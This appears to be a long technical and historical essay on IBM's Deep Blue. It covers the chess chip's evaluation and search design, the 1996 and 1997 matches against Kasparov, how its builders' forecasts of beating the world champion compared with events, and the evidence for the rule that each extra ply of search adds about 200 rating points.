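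The a-file had opened only one move earlier, when White's pawn on a4 captured on b5 and Black's pawn on a6 recaptured. Until then both White rooks stood behind a White pawn, and the ordinary rule would have given them no bonus for the file. The 1997 chip treated a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn as partly transparent, so the rooks behind it received about half the bonus for an open file. Deep Blue kept its rooks there for about ten moves, and Kasparov had to stay ready for the capture throughout. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in the game. Hsu thought the long defence wore Kasparov down, but said Kasparov could still have drawn.

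The team also came to the question about the far end of the file through a test of the old evaluation function. A program adjusted the weights of selected features step by step, and if a weight never settled on a value, the feature was probably too crude. Rooks on files was one of these features, along with king safety and piece mobility. Hsu recalls that the usual term for open files matched grandmasters' moves very badly until the team also took account of where a rook could enter the enemy position.

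The chip had 8,150 adjustable values, about 8,000 of which covered real features. The rest controlled the chip or described impossible positions, such as a pawn on its own first rank. Before each search, a program on the host computer set all the values to suit the position, as Hitech's oracle had done. Unlike Hitech, the chip could rescale some values, including king safety, during the search according to the pieces left on the board.

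### Yes-or-no searches and repeated positions

Belle's search processor stored values for every level of the search. Deep Blue's chip didn't need to, because it ran only null-window searches, which test against a single value. Thompson had used this kind of test to speed up Belle.

When the software needs an exact score, it must run several of these searches. If the score is one of 64 possible values, a single chip can find it in six searches, halving the range each time. Seven chips testing seven evenly spaced values at once cut the range to an eighth each round, so they need only two rounds.

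The 1997 chip also detected repeated positions, which the 1996 version left to the software. It stored the last 32 plies and, for each earlier position, counted the pieces that now stood on different squares. A count of zero meant the position had repeated, and a count of one meant a single move might repeat it. For example, if White moved a rook, Black moved the king into the corner, and White moved the rook back, only Black's king would be out of place. The chip could then allow for a draw before the king returned.

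The same counts helped the chip drop lines that made no progress. Suppose a White bishop takes three moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, while Black moves a rook away and back. If the bishop belongs on that square, White should have moved it there at once, so the chip can stop searching that line. Dropping such lines made little difference in most positions, but it helped in blocked ones with few pieces.

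The chip had no transposition table, which was one reason to keep its searches short.

### A 12-ply search on three levels

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose IBM processors, one master and 29 workers, each of which controlled 16 chess chips. Like most chess programs, Deep Blue searched to a small depth first and then repeatedly went one ply deeper, using each result to order the moves better for the next search. The master could handle the shallow searches with its own 16 chips.

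In a 12-ply search, the master searches the first four plies in software. With six times as many positions at each successive ply, this produces about 1,300 positions, which the master distributes to the processors. They search four plies further from each position, also in software, and reach about 1.7 million positions. Each chip receives one position at a time from a processor, searches the last four plies, runs the quiescence search, and returns the result to that processor.

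A four-ply search, including the quiescence search, covers roughly 2,600 to 5,200 positions, which the chip examines in one to three milliseconds. Meanwhile, the processor controlling the chip runs its own part of the search and gives work to its other chips. If a chip reaches 8,000 positions without finishing, the processor can stop it and divide the job into smaller ones.

If 1.7 million jobs were shared equally among the chips, each chip would get about 3,500, or less than ten seconds of work. In practice, Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies in three minutes. Some of the remaining time was lost because the chips were often idle, and some was spent on the forcing lines.

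These lines ran much deeper than 12 plies. Campbell and colleagues later ran the position in the diagram on Deep Blue Jr., a single-processor version. At a nominal depth of 12, the software searched at least 8 plies ahead and up to 23 in some lines. The chips added an estimated 6 to 16 plies, which puts the deepest lines at 29 to 39.

Deep Blue also managed its time better than Deep Thought, which had lost to Karpov with half its time unused. Deep Blue's target for each move was an equal share of the remaining time, which was three minutes at the start. If its best move suddenly looked worse, or another move began to look better, it could keep searching for up to a third of its remaining time. It often went over three minutes, but reached that limit only once in the 1997 match.

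### Credit for forced moves

Deep Thought extended its search by one ply for every forced move it detected. Deep Blue instead gave the player credits, in quarters of a ply, and extended the search only when they added up to more than two plies. It then extended the search by the excess over two plies, rounded up.

In the table's example, Black makes three threats to delay the loss of a trapped bishop. White gets one ply of credit for saving the queen, 1.25 for stopping a checkmate and two for answering a check with the only legal move. The first two amounts are invented, but Deep Blue often did give two full plies for an only legal move.

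| Plies | White's reply | Credit before extension | Plies added | Credit left | Plies left to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Traps the bishop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3–4 | Saves the queen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–6 | Stops the checkmate | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 7–8 | Moves the king out of check | 3.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 9–10 | Takes the bishop | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |

The search reaches the capture on ply 10, as it did with Deep Thought's method, but the first forced move does not extend it. Positions with one forced reply are very common, and an ordinary search can usually handle them, so Deep Blue extended only lines with several forced replies.

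Each side had its own credit. When White's credit extended the search, Black's credit fell by the same amount, but never below zero. This kept the search from growing without end when both sides' moves were forced.

Deep Blue also gave smaller credits when a position had two or three good moves instead of one. To detect threats, it let one side skip a turn in the search. If that side then lost quickly, the opponent had been threatening something. Most of these tests needed extra searches. The team estimated that the whole scheme reduced Deep Blue's full-width depth by two plies, so without its extensions it could have looked about 14 plies ahead in every line.

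### The match of 1996

The 1996 version was barely finished when it played in Philadelphia. Chabris reports that the team could not use the full machine until about two weeks before the match, and that the program still tended to fail about once every four hours. Benjamin said they had been "only able to scratch the surface of teaching it chess knowledge."

Deep Blue won the first game in 37 moves, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at the regulation time control. On move 23 it gave up a pawn to break up Kasparov's pawns and bring its queen in behind them. Kasparov attacked Deep Blue's king, but the machine took more pawns and defended accurately, leaving him with no attack.

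Kasparov won the second game in six hours by slow manoeuvring, and the next two were drawn. In the fifth he offered a draw on move 23, when he was short of time. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov, but its team treated the match as an experiment and declined. The machine then played a series of weak moves and lost. In the last game Kasparov boxed in Deep Blue's pieces until they could hardly move, although the machine was a pawn ahead at the end.

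Deep Blue's top sustained speed was more than a hundred times Deep Thought's, but Kasparov still won that last game by gradually restricting the machine's pieces, much as he had against Deep Thought in New York.

### 480 chips that did the work of about 50

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Peak positions per second, one chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Sustained positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 126 million on average |
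| Evaluation features | About 6,400 | About 8,000 |
| Score, Deep Blue–Kasparov | 2–4 | 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 average covers every search in the match that lasted more than a minute. Deep Blue searched around 100 million positions per second when the position was tactical and close to 200 million when it was quiet, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. Hsu usually gives the speed as 200 million, which is fair only for quiet positions.

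The chips' combined peak speed almost tripled between the matches, to about a billion positions per second, but the sustained speed rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.5. If each extra ply takes six times the work, that increase adds 0.1 to 0.5 ply of search depth.

Inefficiency in the parallel search accounted for much of the difference. The team's best measurements came from a machine with 24 chips. In quiet positions it was 18 times as fast as a single chip, an efficiency of 75 percent. In positions with many deep forcing lines it was only seven times as fast, an efficiency of about 30 percent. For the full machine the team had only indirect evidence, which suggested efficiencies of 12 percent in quiet positions and 8 percent in tactical ones. By these estimates, its 480 chips did as much useful work as 38 to 58 perfectly efficient chips. It had 20 times as many chips as the smaller machine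 but did only three to five and a half times as much useful work, which is not enough to search one ply deeper.

Deep Blue's extensions made alpha-beta search even harder to divide among processors. Two positions at the same depth could take very different amounts of work, so some chips had nothing to do while others finished. All of them had to wait at the end of each stage before the machine could search one ply deeper. The master handed out the work and collected the results, and with 29 workers it became the bottleneck. The team gave each worker its next job in advance to shorten the wait. The waste was still much greater than the team had expected in 1995, when they assumed 30 percent efficiency for a planned machine with about 1,000 chips.

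Hsu estimates that more work on the software would have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, adding 0.4 to 0.8 ply, or about 80 to 155 rating points by the old rule for converting search depth to rating. But the team left the parallel search almost unchanged between the two matches with Kasparov, because they considered it acceptable and believed that he had won the first match by finding gaps in the machine's chess knowledge.

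Early tests of the 1997 chip support that choice. The first working system had one chip, and a bug and a slow clock limited it to 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed. That was about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC, yet it won all ten games against two of the top programs, so its evaluation and search must have been better. Hsu warns against estimating the chip's playing strength from such results, because it kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents.

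Deep Blue Jr. gave a better indication of playing strength. It scored more than three points for every one it lost against the project's grandmasters, whose international ratings were in the high 2500s. By the rating formula, that result puts Deep Blue Jr. above 2700.

### The rematch

In 1997 Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and they drew the other three. None of the openings the team had prepared specially for him came up. Deep Blue instead relied partly on a method carried over from Deep Thought 2. A program summarised 700,000 games and gave each known move a bonus of up to half a pawn, based on how often strong players had chosen it, how recently, and with what results. If a move had a bonus of 10 points, Deep Blue preferred it unless its search found another more than 10 points better.

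The stored endgame patterns were useful in the fourth game, which might have led to endings with rook and pawn against rook that the chips could recognise as draws.

Shortly before the match, an automatic tuning program indicated that the team's weights for the pawns sheltering a king were too low, so the team raised them. Hsu recalls that they raised the king safety values so far that the total could reach its upper limit, beyond which the chip could not distinguish a king in great danger from one in even greater danger. He connects this with Deep Blue weakening its own king's shelter in the first game to open up Kasparov's, although he says the right move was unclear.

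The high value Deep Blue gave to attacks on the king helped it in the last game. It gave up a knight for a pawn to expose Kasparov's king, which left it two pawns behind by the usual count of material. According to Hsu, Deep Blue's evaluation put it about one pawn ahead, so it valued the attack at roughly three pawns. It kept attacking instead of winning back material, and Kasparov soon resigned.

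Kasparov had some reason to allow the sacrifice. Shortly before the match, a computer chess publication had described someone easily beating a computer with Black from the same position. An international master afterwards did the same against the commercial programs of the day, which won back a pawn, let the attack fade and lost. Hsu thinks the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost from this position too, because it gave too little weight to king safety.

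## When did the builders expect to beat the champion, and how far off were they?

Deep Blue won its match on 11 May 1997. The table shows the gap between each forecast and that date, or the date of another event if the forecast named one. If a builder gave only a year, the gap is counted from the end of that year. A plus sign means the event came later than forecast.

| Who and when | Forecast | Condition | What happened | Error in years |
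|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berliner, November 1985 | Computers need ten years to compete with players like Kasparov | None | Deep Blue won a game in February 1996 and a match in May 1997 | +0.2 or +1.5 |
| Berliner, November 1985 | Hitech in the US top 50 by the end of 1986 | None | In the top 150 in July 1988 | More than +1.5 |
| Berliner, autumn 1988 | A computer is world champion by 1998 | Ratings keep rising by about 45 points a year | Match won in May 1997 | −0.6 to −1.6 |
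| Berliner, according to a report of February 1989 (doubtful) | Deep Thought's successor is stronger than Kasparov within three years | None | Match won in May 1997 | +5.2 |
| Hsu, May 1989 | A program can beat the champion in 1994 | None | Match won in May 1997 | +2.4 |
| Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell and Nowatzyk, October 1990 | The next machine plays its first game in 1992 | None | The complete machine first played in February 1996 | +3.1 |
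| The same | It beats Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992" | A billion positions per second, plus other improvements | Match won in May 1997 at 126 million | +4.4 |
| Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, July 1995 | "The time is at hand" | None | Match won 22 months later | No date given |
| Hsu, March 1996 | A win "could happen next time" | None | Deep Blue won the next match | 0 |
| Hsu, spring 1999 | A desktop machine beats the champion "as early as the year 2000" | A new chess chip for consumers | A PC program won in December 2006 | +5.9 |
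| Hsu, spring 1999 | Go may stay out of reach "in the near future" | None | A program beat a top player in 2016 | Correct |

### Berliner's straight line

In November 1985, the month Kasparov became champion, Berliner predicted that computers would need another ten years to compete with players like Kasparov. The Los Angeles Times paraphrased him, so the vague word "compete" may not be his. In February 1996, three months after the ten years ended, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, and their match was tied after four games. If competing means winning a match, Berliner was off by a year and a half. He was further off about his own machine, Hitech, which was still only in the top 150 nineteen months after his deadline.

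In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), Berliner predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if ratings kept rising at the same rate. He calculated that rate starting from MacHack VI, an MIT program rated about 1440 in 1966–67. Hitech's rating of 2405 was 965 points higher, a gain of about 45 points a year.

Berliner doesn't state what rating a champion would need. Ten more years at 45 points a year take his trend line from 2405 to 2855, about midway between the figures then in use. The Los Angeles Times put the best human near 2800, and a 1990 comparison by Hsu and colleagues implies 2900 for Kasparov's record. Berliner's line passes 2800 in spring 1997 and 2900 in mid-1999.

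He was partly lucky in his choice of starting point. Hitech had gained about 62 points a year since October 1985, and at that rate a computer would have reached 2855 in late 1995. In 1986, Levy had drawn a similar line through the ratings from 1967 to 1985, and it reached the champion's level in 1994, as Jay Whitley recounts in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). The same method could therefore give dates at least four years apart. Berliner's use of 22 years of data helped by averaging out the fast and slow periods, and he warned that progress had not been continuous.

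In February 1989, Rocks wrote in *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a column in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, that Berliner expected the "son of Deep Thought" to be stronger than Kasparov within three years. That contradicts the much later date of 1998 that Berliner had published a few months before. Rocks also calls Berliner the head of the Deep Thought project, but Hsu and colleagues write that the university's computer chess faculty had no connection with their team. Rocks may have credited Berliner with something a member of that team said.

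### Hsu's answer in Edmonton

At the May 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to beat the world champion. Hsu said 1994. Phelps and Whitley report his answer second-hand, from a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn.

Hsu was more optimistic than most. Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, answered 2000, Levy 2014, and David Cahlander "never". The average of the answers that named a year was 2005, and Whitley thought the median was about 2000. Hsu's date was 2.4 years too early and the median was about three years too late, so the machine's builder was slightly more accurate than the typical expert. Levy's answer was 20 years later than the date from his own graph, which suggests he did not trust the graph.

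The question doesn't specify a game or a match, but Hyatt later recalled that everyone had understood it to mean a match. If Hsu was thinking of a single game, he was off by only about a year, because Deep Blue won one in February 1996.

In March 1993 Hyatt changed his forecast to some time between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years working on isolated passed pawns, which are passed pawns that no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes is lost, and telling which will happen can require looking further ahead than any program could. Hyatt could usually make a judgment that his program couldn't. He thought that players like Kasparov could survive a machine's tactics and exploit weaknesses like this one. He also doubted that Deep Blue would search 14 plies deep.

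Hyatt was right about the 14 plies. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 in 1997, and Kasparov had exploited its gaps the year before. But it still beat Kasparov at least twelve and a half years before Hyatt's new date. Hyatt knew the remaining problems better than almost anyone, but Deep Blue could win a six-game match without solving them all.

### A billion positions per second

IBM announced a speed for its machine before the builders gave a date for beating the champion. Chess for All Ages (2015) quotes a report of 1 November 1989 on Kasparov's visit to Harvard. An IBM representative there said that some of the Deep Thought team would build a machine to challenge him, running at a billion moves per second. Kasparov replied that he would find a way to deal with computers once they were strong enough to worry him. That month Hsu told the Los Angeles Times that the champion would eventually lose and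 that "the question is when." Kasparov did not expect a computer to beat the champion before the end of the century.

In October 1990, Hsu and colleagues predicted in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that their planned machine would beat Kasparov, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They described a chip that would search at least three million moves per second and a parallel computer that would combine 1,000 of these chips. They expected the machine to play its first game "some time in 1992". They believed its speed alone would make it a serious challenger to Kasparov, and that a long list of other improvements would enable it to win.

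The next table compares this plan and a revised one from 1995 with the machines that played Kasparov. It gives peak speeds for single chips and sustained speeds for whole machines.

| | Plan of October 1990 | Plan of July 1995 | Machine of February 1996 | Machine of May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 1,000 | 1,024 | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, one chip | At least 3 million | 3–5 million | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
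| Positions per second, whole machine | About 1 billion | About 1 billion | 50–100 million | 126 million on average |
| Full-width search depth | 14–15 plies | Not stated | About 12 plies | 12.2 plies |

In October 1990 the team expected 1,000 chips to be at least 300 times as fast as one. At three million positions per second per chip, that gives 900 million positions per second, about seven times the speed of Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had fewer than half the planned chips, which accounts for a factor of 2.1, and each chip was slower by a factor of about 1.3. The largest factor, 2.6, came from the parallel search, because the team had expected to sustain 30 percent of the chips' combined peak speed and Deep Blue sustained about 12 percent.

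A complete set of 1,000 chips would therefore not have reached a billion positions per second either. Even if the larger machine had kept its chips as busy as the smaller one did, it would have searched about 260 million per second.

IBM never built the machine that the team described in 1990, which was meant to search a billion positions per second. Deep Blue won at about an eighth of that speed. The team had also come to think it needed less than a billion, and in 1995 Hsu and colleagues estimated that 150 million positions per second might be enough to match Kasparov.

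### Waiting for the chip

The team did complete Deep Thought 2 on time, in 1991, and Chess for All Ages lists a report from that March headed "Deep Thought 2 vs. 7 German GMs". But the machine still used Hsu's old move generator and was 200 to 300 times slower than the one the team had promised for 1992.

The new chip took much longer. The main sources for its history are Chabris, who followed the project, and the 1995 paper by Hsu and colleagues.

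| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The team publishes its plan for 1992 |
| 1991 | The first software for Deep Thought 2 is ready, and work on the new chip goes into full swing |
| November 1994 | The team starts a final push to finish the chip |
| December 1994 | The team proposes a match to Kasparov |
| May 1995 | IBM announces that both sides have signed contracts |
| July 1995 | The chip design goes to the manufacturer |
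| September 1995 | The first chips arrive, with a serious bug |
| January 1996 | Corrected chips arrive |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue loses its first match with Kasparov |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue wins the rematch |

The win came 52 months after the end of 1992. The first chip arrived about 32 months into that period, getting a complete machine ready for the first match took the next five, and work for the rematch took the last 15. Most of the delay therefore came from designing the chip, which Hsu did largely by himself.

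The team did not explain how it had arrived at 1992. Hsu's move generator had taken only ten months from first design to working copies, which may have misled the team. Even if the new chip had taken twice as long, it would have been ready in mid-1992. But the new chip was a whole chess machine with about 30 times as many transistors, and its design alone took over three years.

Chabris blames the missed date on a schedule that was too ambitious for a team of three. He adds that the project was nearly canceled more than once.

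A win in 1992 would have been unlikely even if the team had designed its chip faster. The team needed 20 months to go from its first chips to beating Kasparov. At that pace, it would have needed chips by April 1991 to win by the end of 1992, only six months after publishing the plan. Chips that arrived at the start of 1992 would have led to a win in September 1993.

### How firm was the date?

In March 1996 John Horgan of *Scientific American* asked the team about its article and why the machine had not reached a rating of 3200 by 1992, as its builders had predicted (Horgan 1996, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, replied that "our project did take longer than expected." Campbell objected to the question, saying that the team had never predicted such a rating for itself. He said many people had misread a graph in the article, although the team had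 qualified the prediction with "some very careful words".

Campbell was right about the rating. The article's text gives a figure of 3400, higher than the one Horgan used, but only if the old relation between speed and strength continued to hold. The team also expressed its doubts at the time. In the newsgroup discussion *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990), the French commentator Pierre Nolot asked why the builders wrote only that the machine could threaten Kasparov, when a 600-point lead should give it about 24 points out of 25 against him. Hsu replied within two days, calling the figure "simple minded extrapolation" and saying that the team had reservations about it.

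Hsu and colleagues wrote without any condition that they expected the machine to play in 1992, and that its hardware would be more than 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought. Both forecasts were wrong, and careful wording about playing strength does not excuse them, because they concerned only when the team would finish the machine and how fast it would be. Tan concedes the delay in reply.

The forecast of a win is harder to score because "perhaps as soon as 1992" gives the earliest date the team thought possible, which is usually well before the date it thought most likely. Hsu's answer in Edmonton suggests that his best guess was about 1994, which would reduce the error from 4.4 years to 2.4. But he gave that answer more than a year earlier, before he joined IBM, and he may have become more optimistic once he had the company's support.

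Few readers would have made this distinction, since the article gave no later, more likely date. By 1995, according to Chabris, the chess world was growing impatient with the team's failure to deliver "its promise of a machine at Kasparov's level." The team had promised less than that, but it had twice named 1992 in print, once as the year of the first game and once as the year of a possible win.

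From October 1990 to the end of 1992 is 26 months. The win took 79, three times as long.

### A more careful paper and another missed plan

Hsu and colleagues were more cautious in their July 1995 paper. They believed that "the time is at hand" and that Deep Blue "could be the machine to do it," but gave no date. As examples of excessive optimism about computer chess, they cited the scientist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, and Kasparov, who expected grandmasters to hold out against computers until 2000. They did not mention the earlier article's forecast of 1992, though two of the three had co-written that article.

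They were still too optimistic about the hardware. The paper describes a cabinet about 1.8 metres tall that would hold eight boards with 128 chess chips each and a shared hardware transposition table. It implies that the machine would be ready before the match seven months later, but the design was unfinished and the chip had only just gone to the manufacturer.

The machine that played in February had a fifth of those chips, and its general-purpose hardware also differed from the plan. In 1995 the team had planned to control all the chips from a single host computer. The team noted that an IBM SP2, a supercomputer made of many linked workstations, could in theory manage up to 512 chips, but had "no plan to do so at the moment." Both versions of Deep Blue ended up using a computer of this kind. Chabris reports that Hoane was largely responsible for moving 500,000 lines of code to the SP2,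 and worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, for over two months to get the machine running.

The estimates improved once the chips existed and nobody had to guess how long they would take to build. Three months before the match, the forecast for the whole machine was 50 million positions per second, a twentieth of the figure in the July paper. Chabris puts the actual speed at about 100 million, twice the forecast. The team's later account gives a range of 50 to 100 million, so the machine at least roughly matched the forecast.

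### After the first match

Three weeks after Kasparov won the 1996 match, Horgan asked when Deep Blue would beat the champion, and Hsu said it "could happen next time even with the same machine". Deep Blue won the next match, 14 months after the interview. The team had enlarged and redesigned the machine by then, so the result doesn't show that the old one could have won.

Tan was far more confident about a larger machine. The match computer had 32 processors, and IBM had one with 128 in the same building. He said that with 128 or 512 processors, the team could have had "100-percent certainty" of beating Kasparov.

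The old rule of 200 rating points per ply does not support this. A 4–2 loss corresponds to a rating deficit of 120 points. Four times as many processors and chess chips could add at most 0.8 ply, or about 155 points. Deep Blue would then have been 35 points ahead of Kasparov, with an expected score of 3.3 out of six. With 512 processors it could have gained about 310 points, for an expected score of 4.5, making it a clear favourite but not a certain winner. Both estimates assume perfect efficiency, which Deep Blue never came close to.

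Deep Blue also gained less speed before the rematch than Hoane had hoped. In July 1996 Chabris reported that Hoane thought he and Hsu could, given plenty of time, make the machine search up to five times as many positions per second. That would have been up to 500 million, based on the 100 million that Chabris gives for Philadelphia. The machine's highest sustained speed in the rematch was well below that, partly because the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead. Hoane's hope for more speed was a poor guide to what the team would do, but it had little to do with when Deep Blue won.

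When Horgan asked whether it was only a matter of time before Deep Blue beat Kasparov easily, everyone in the room nodded. But the 1997 match was tied going into the last game. Hsu notes that the 1997 machine played only the six games of that match.

### Desktop chess and Go

In spring 1999 Hsu announced that he was forming a company to make a chess chip for consumers. The Deep Blue chip had used an old manufacturing process with 0.6-micron features. He calculated that a new design at 0.35 microns could search about 30 million positions per second, at least 12 times as many as the Deep Blue chip. At 0.18 microns, he thought, one chip with four chess processors could sustain a higher search speed than the entire 1997 Deep Blue. He said a desktop machine with the new chip might beat the world champion in a formal match "as early as the year 2000".

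Hsu had again given the earliest possible date for a machine whose chip did not yet exist. He allowed about 21 months to build the chip, finish the product and play a match that the champion would first have to agree to, steps that had taken about five years with Deep Blue.

No desktop machine beat the champion in 2000. In December 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, by four points to two, running on a PC with ordinary processors and no chess chip. Hsu's forecast was about six years too early, a larger error than for the 1992 date, and the special hardware he had based it on turned out to be unnecessary.

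Hsu was more cautious about Go, the East Asian board game, which he thought might still be "well beyond a computer's reach in the near future." He was right for well over a decade. In 2007 he argued that brute-force computation could soon overtake humans at Go as it had at chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, but nine years is longer than "soon" suggests. AlphaGo also took a different approach from the one Hsu had in mind, depending on neural networks that had learned which moves to consider and how to judge positions.

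## Did more speed bring the playing strength the builders calculated?

To predict when a machine would beat Kasparov, the builders had to work out how fast it would need to be. Regan (2019) explains in *Rating computer science via chess in memoriam daniel kopec and hans berliner* that designers had few chances to test a machine against strong players, so they had to forecast its skill on the human rating scale. They relied on the rule that each extra ply of search added 200 rating points. Much of the evidence for this rule came from games in which Thompson had Belle play itself.

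### Belle against Belle

Thompson ran 20-game matches between two versions of Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The 4-ply version scored 16 out of 20 against the 3-ply version, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points under the rating formula. The 5-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the 4-ply version, a lead of about 170 points.

The first experiment, published in 1982, covered depths from 3 to 8 plies in five such matches. The average gain was 246 points per ply, according to Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000). In a second experiment, published in 1983, Condon and Thompson used six versions with depths from 4 to 9 plies. Each version played 20 games against each of the others, 300 in total, and the average gain was 217 points.

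Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1995 that Belle's gains from deeper search had begun to "seriously taper off" beyond 8 plies. But the deepest version searched only 9 plies, so the experiments included only one step beyond 8, and just 20 games tested that step directly. Heinz sees a slight flattening from 6 plies onwards but doubts that the data can establish any flattening.

Heinz estimates the standard error of a score as √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*), where *w* is the share of points won and *n* the number of games. For 15 points out of 20, *w* is 0.75 and the standard error is about 0.10. With 95 percent confidence, the true share lies between 0.56 and 0.94, so the winning version could be anywhere from 40 to 480 rating points stronger. The formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, which overstates the uncertainty somewhat, but 20 games are still far too few to show whether the seventh ply was worth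 more than the eighth. Heinz thinks at least 1,000 games per match are necessary.

The average gain is more reliable because it uses all the games. By the same formula, the 100 games of the first experiment give an average gain of between about 170 and 350 points per ply. Thompson's work therefore supports a gain of around 200 points at the depths he tried, but provides very little evidence about greater depths.

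Thompson seems to have agreed. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled that the curve had to level off eventually, but that he couldn't tell where because his measurements came from its steep part. He also remembered calculating, in a rough way he called "fake-y", that a machine would be world class at around 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies when it beat Kasparov. That would make his forecast one of the best any builder produced, but he described it eight years after the match.

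The rule also had a second form, which doesn't quite agree with the first. Thompson remembered a gain of 100 points for every doubling of speed, and Hsu and colleagues treat "close to 100" points per doubling as equivalent to 200 points per ply. Searching one ply deeper requires six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings, so 100 points per doubling would make a ply worth 260 points, while 200 points per ply would make a doubling worth 77. The difference is small over one ply, but it comes to more than 200 rating points for a machine 1,000 times faster. The builders used the lower figure, 200 points per ply, in their published calculations.

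### Why a program gains so much against itself

An extra ply should be worth less against people than in self-play. Two versions of one program have the same gaps in their chess knowledge. If neither counts a blocked bishop as a weakness, both will end up with one equally often and neither can exploit it. Tactics then decide most games, and the deeper version calculates further in nearly every line. A grandmaster has the knowledge the program lacks and can use it to win, as Kasparov did in his first game against Deep Thought.

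Other programmers repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs. Heinz collected the results and added a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial PC program.

| Program | Published | Depths, in plies | Games per match | Rating points per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
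| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 80 | 200 |
| Fritz 6 | 2000 | 5–12 | 1,050–3,000 | 169 at best, 84 at the greatest depth |

The early experiments found gains of roughly 200 rating points, with no clear decline. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that the deeper version usually scores about 80 percent. It argues that the returns do diminish and that self-play hides this. As Heinz summarises the explanation, chess programs make many errors and their games against themselves are unusually long, so the deeper version has many chances to exploit a mistake. A companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997), calls the steady gains reported for chess misleading.

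Heinz was not convinced by their statistics, but his own experiment supported their conclusion. The gain for Fritz fell from 169 points for the seventh ply to 118 for the ninth and 84 for the twelfth. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games at almost every depth, but its wins fell from 56 percent at the shallowest setting to 36 percent at the deepest as draws became more common. Going from 9 plies to 12 added about 300 points in all, half of what the builders' rule gives.

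Fritz's results show that an extra ply of search was not always worth 200 points. They don't establish how much Deep Blue should have gained, because Fritz was a different program. It also pruned some lines and extended others, so one of its plies is not the same as a ply of full-width search.

Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1995 that later games, both between machines and against people, had confirmed the 200-point rule, and that the tapering "did not actually happen" when faster machines appeared. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve gave for their speed.

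They weren't sure why, but offered three possible explanations: Belle may not have been optimised for higher speeds, the top programs of the late 1980s searched selectively, and deep searchers may need different chess knowledge. If any of them is right, better design produced part of the steady gain in strength that had seemed to come from speed.

### From 750,000 positions to a rating of 3400

The most ambitious use of the rule appeared in October 1990, when Hsu and colleagues described their planned successor to Deep Thought. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions per second, and the new machine was to search a billion, about 1,333 times as many. If each additional ply requires six times the speed, four more plies require 1,296 times the speed. At 200 points per ply, they would add 800 points. Deep Thought had performed at slightly above 2600, so the new machine would play at 3400.

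The article put the machine's calculated rating, 3400, at 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of 2900 on the article's scale. A player with a 500-point lead should score 5.7 points out of six.

No machine ever tested the forecast directly, because Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in 1997. But the rule can also be applied to that speed, which was 168 times Deep Thought's. The increase gives 2.9 more plies, or about 570 rating points, and a rating of about 3170. Deep Blue should then have been some 270 rating points stronger than Kasparov and scored about five out of six. It scored 3.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points.

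Six games leave a wide margin of error. Half of the 1997 games were draws, and at that rate chance can easily move a six-game score by 1.65 points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with a machine rated anywhere from 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above him. A machine 270 rating points stronger than Kasparov would have had a 4 to 7 percent chance of scoring 3.5 or less, depending on how often it drew. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that may have been drawn. If that game had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and the implied lead would have been zero.

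The 1996 match makes chance a much less likely explanation. At 50 to 100 million positions per second, that year's Deep Blue should, by the rule, have been 170 to 250 rating points above Kasparov, with an expected score of 4.4 to 4.8 out of six, but it scored two. Even a machine of the strength predicted for the lower speed would do that badly only about once in 75 matches. Over both matches, the rule gives an expected score of more than nine points out of 12, and Deep Blue scored 5.5.

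The extrapolation of 1990 was too high, then, probably by 200 points or more.

### 150 million positions per second

In 1995 Hsu and colleagues worked backward from Kasparov's strength to the speed needed to match it. They estimated a 550-point gap, including 200 points for his study of Deep Thought's games. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap meant searching 2.75 plies deeper, which they rounded up to three. Three more plies required 216 times Deep Thought's speed of 700,000 positions per second, or about 150 million.

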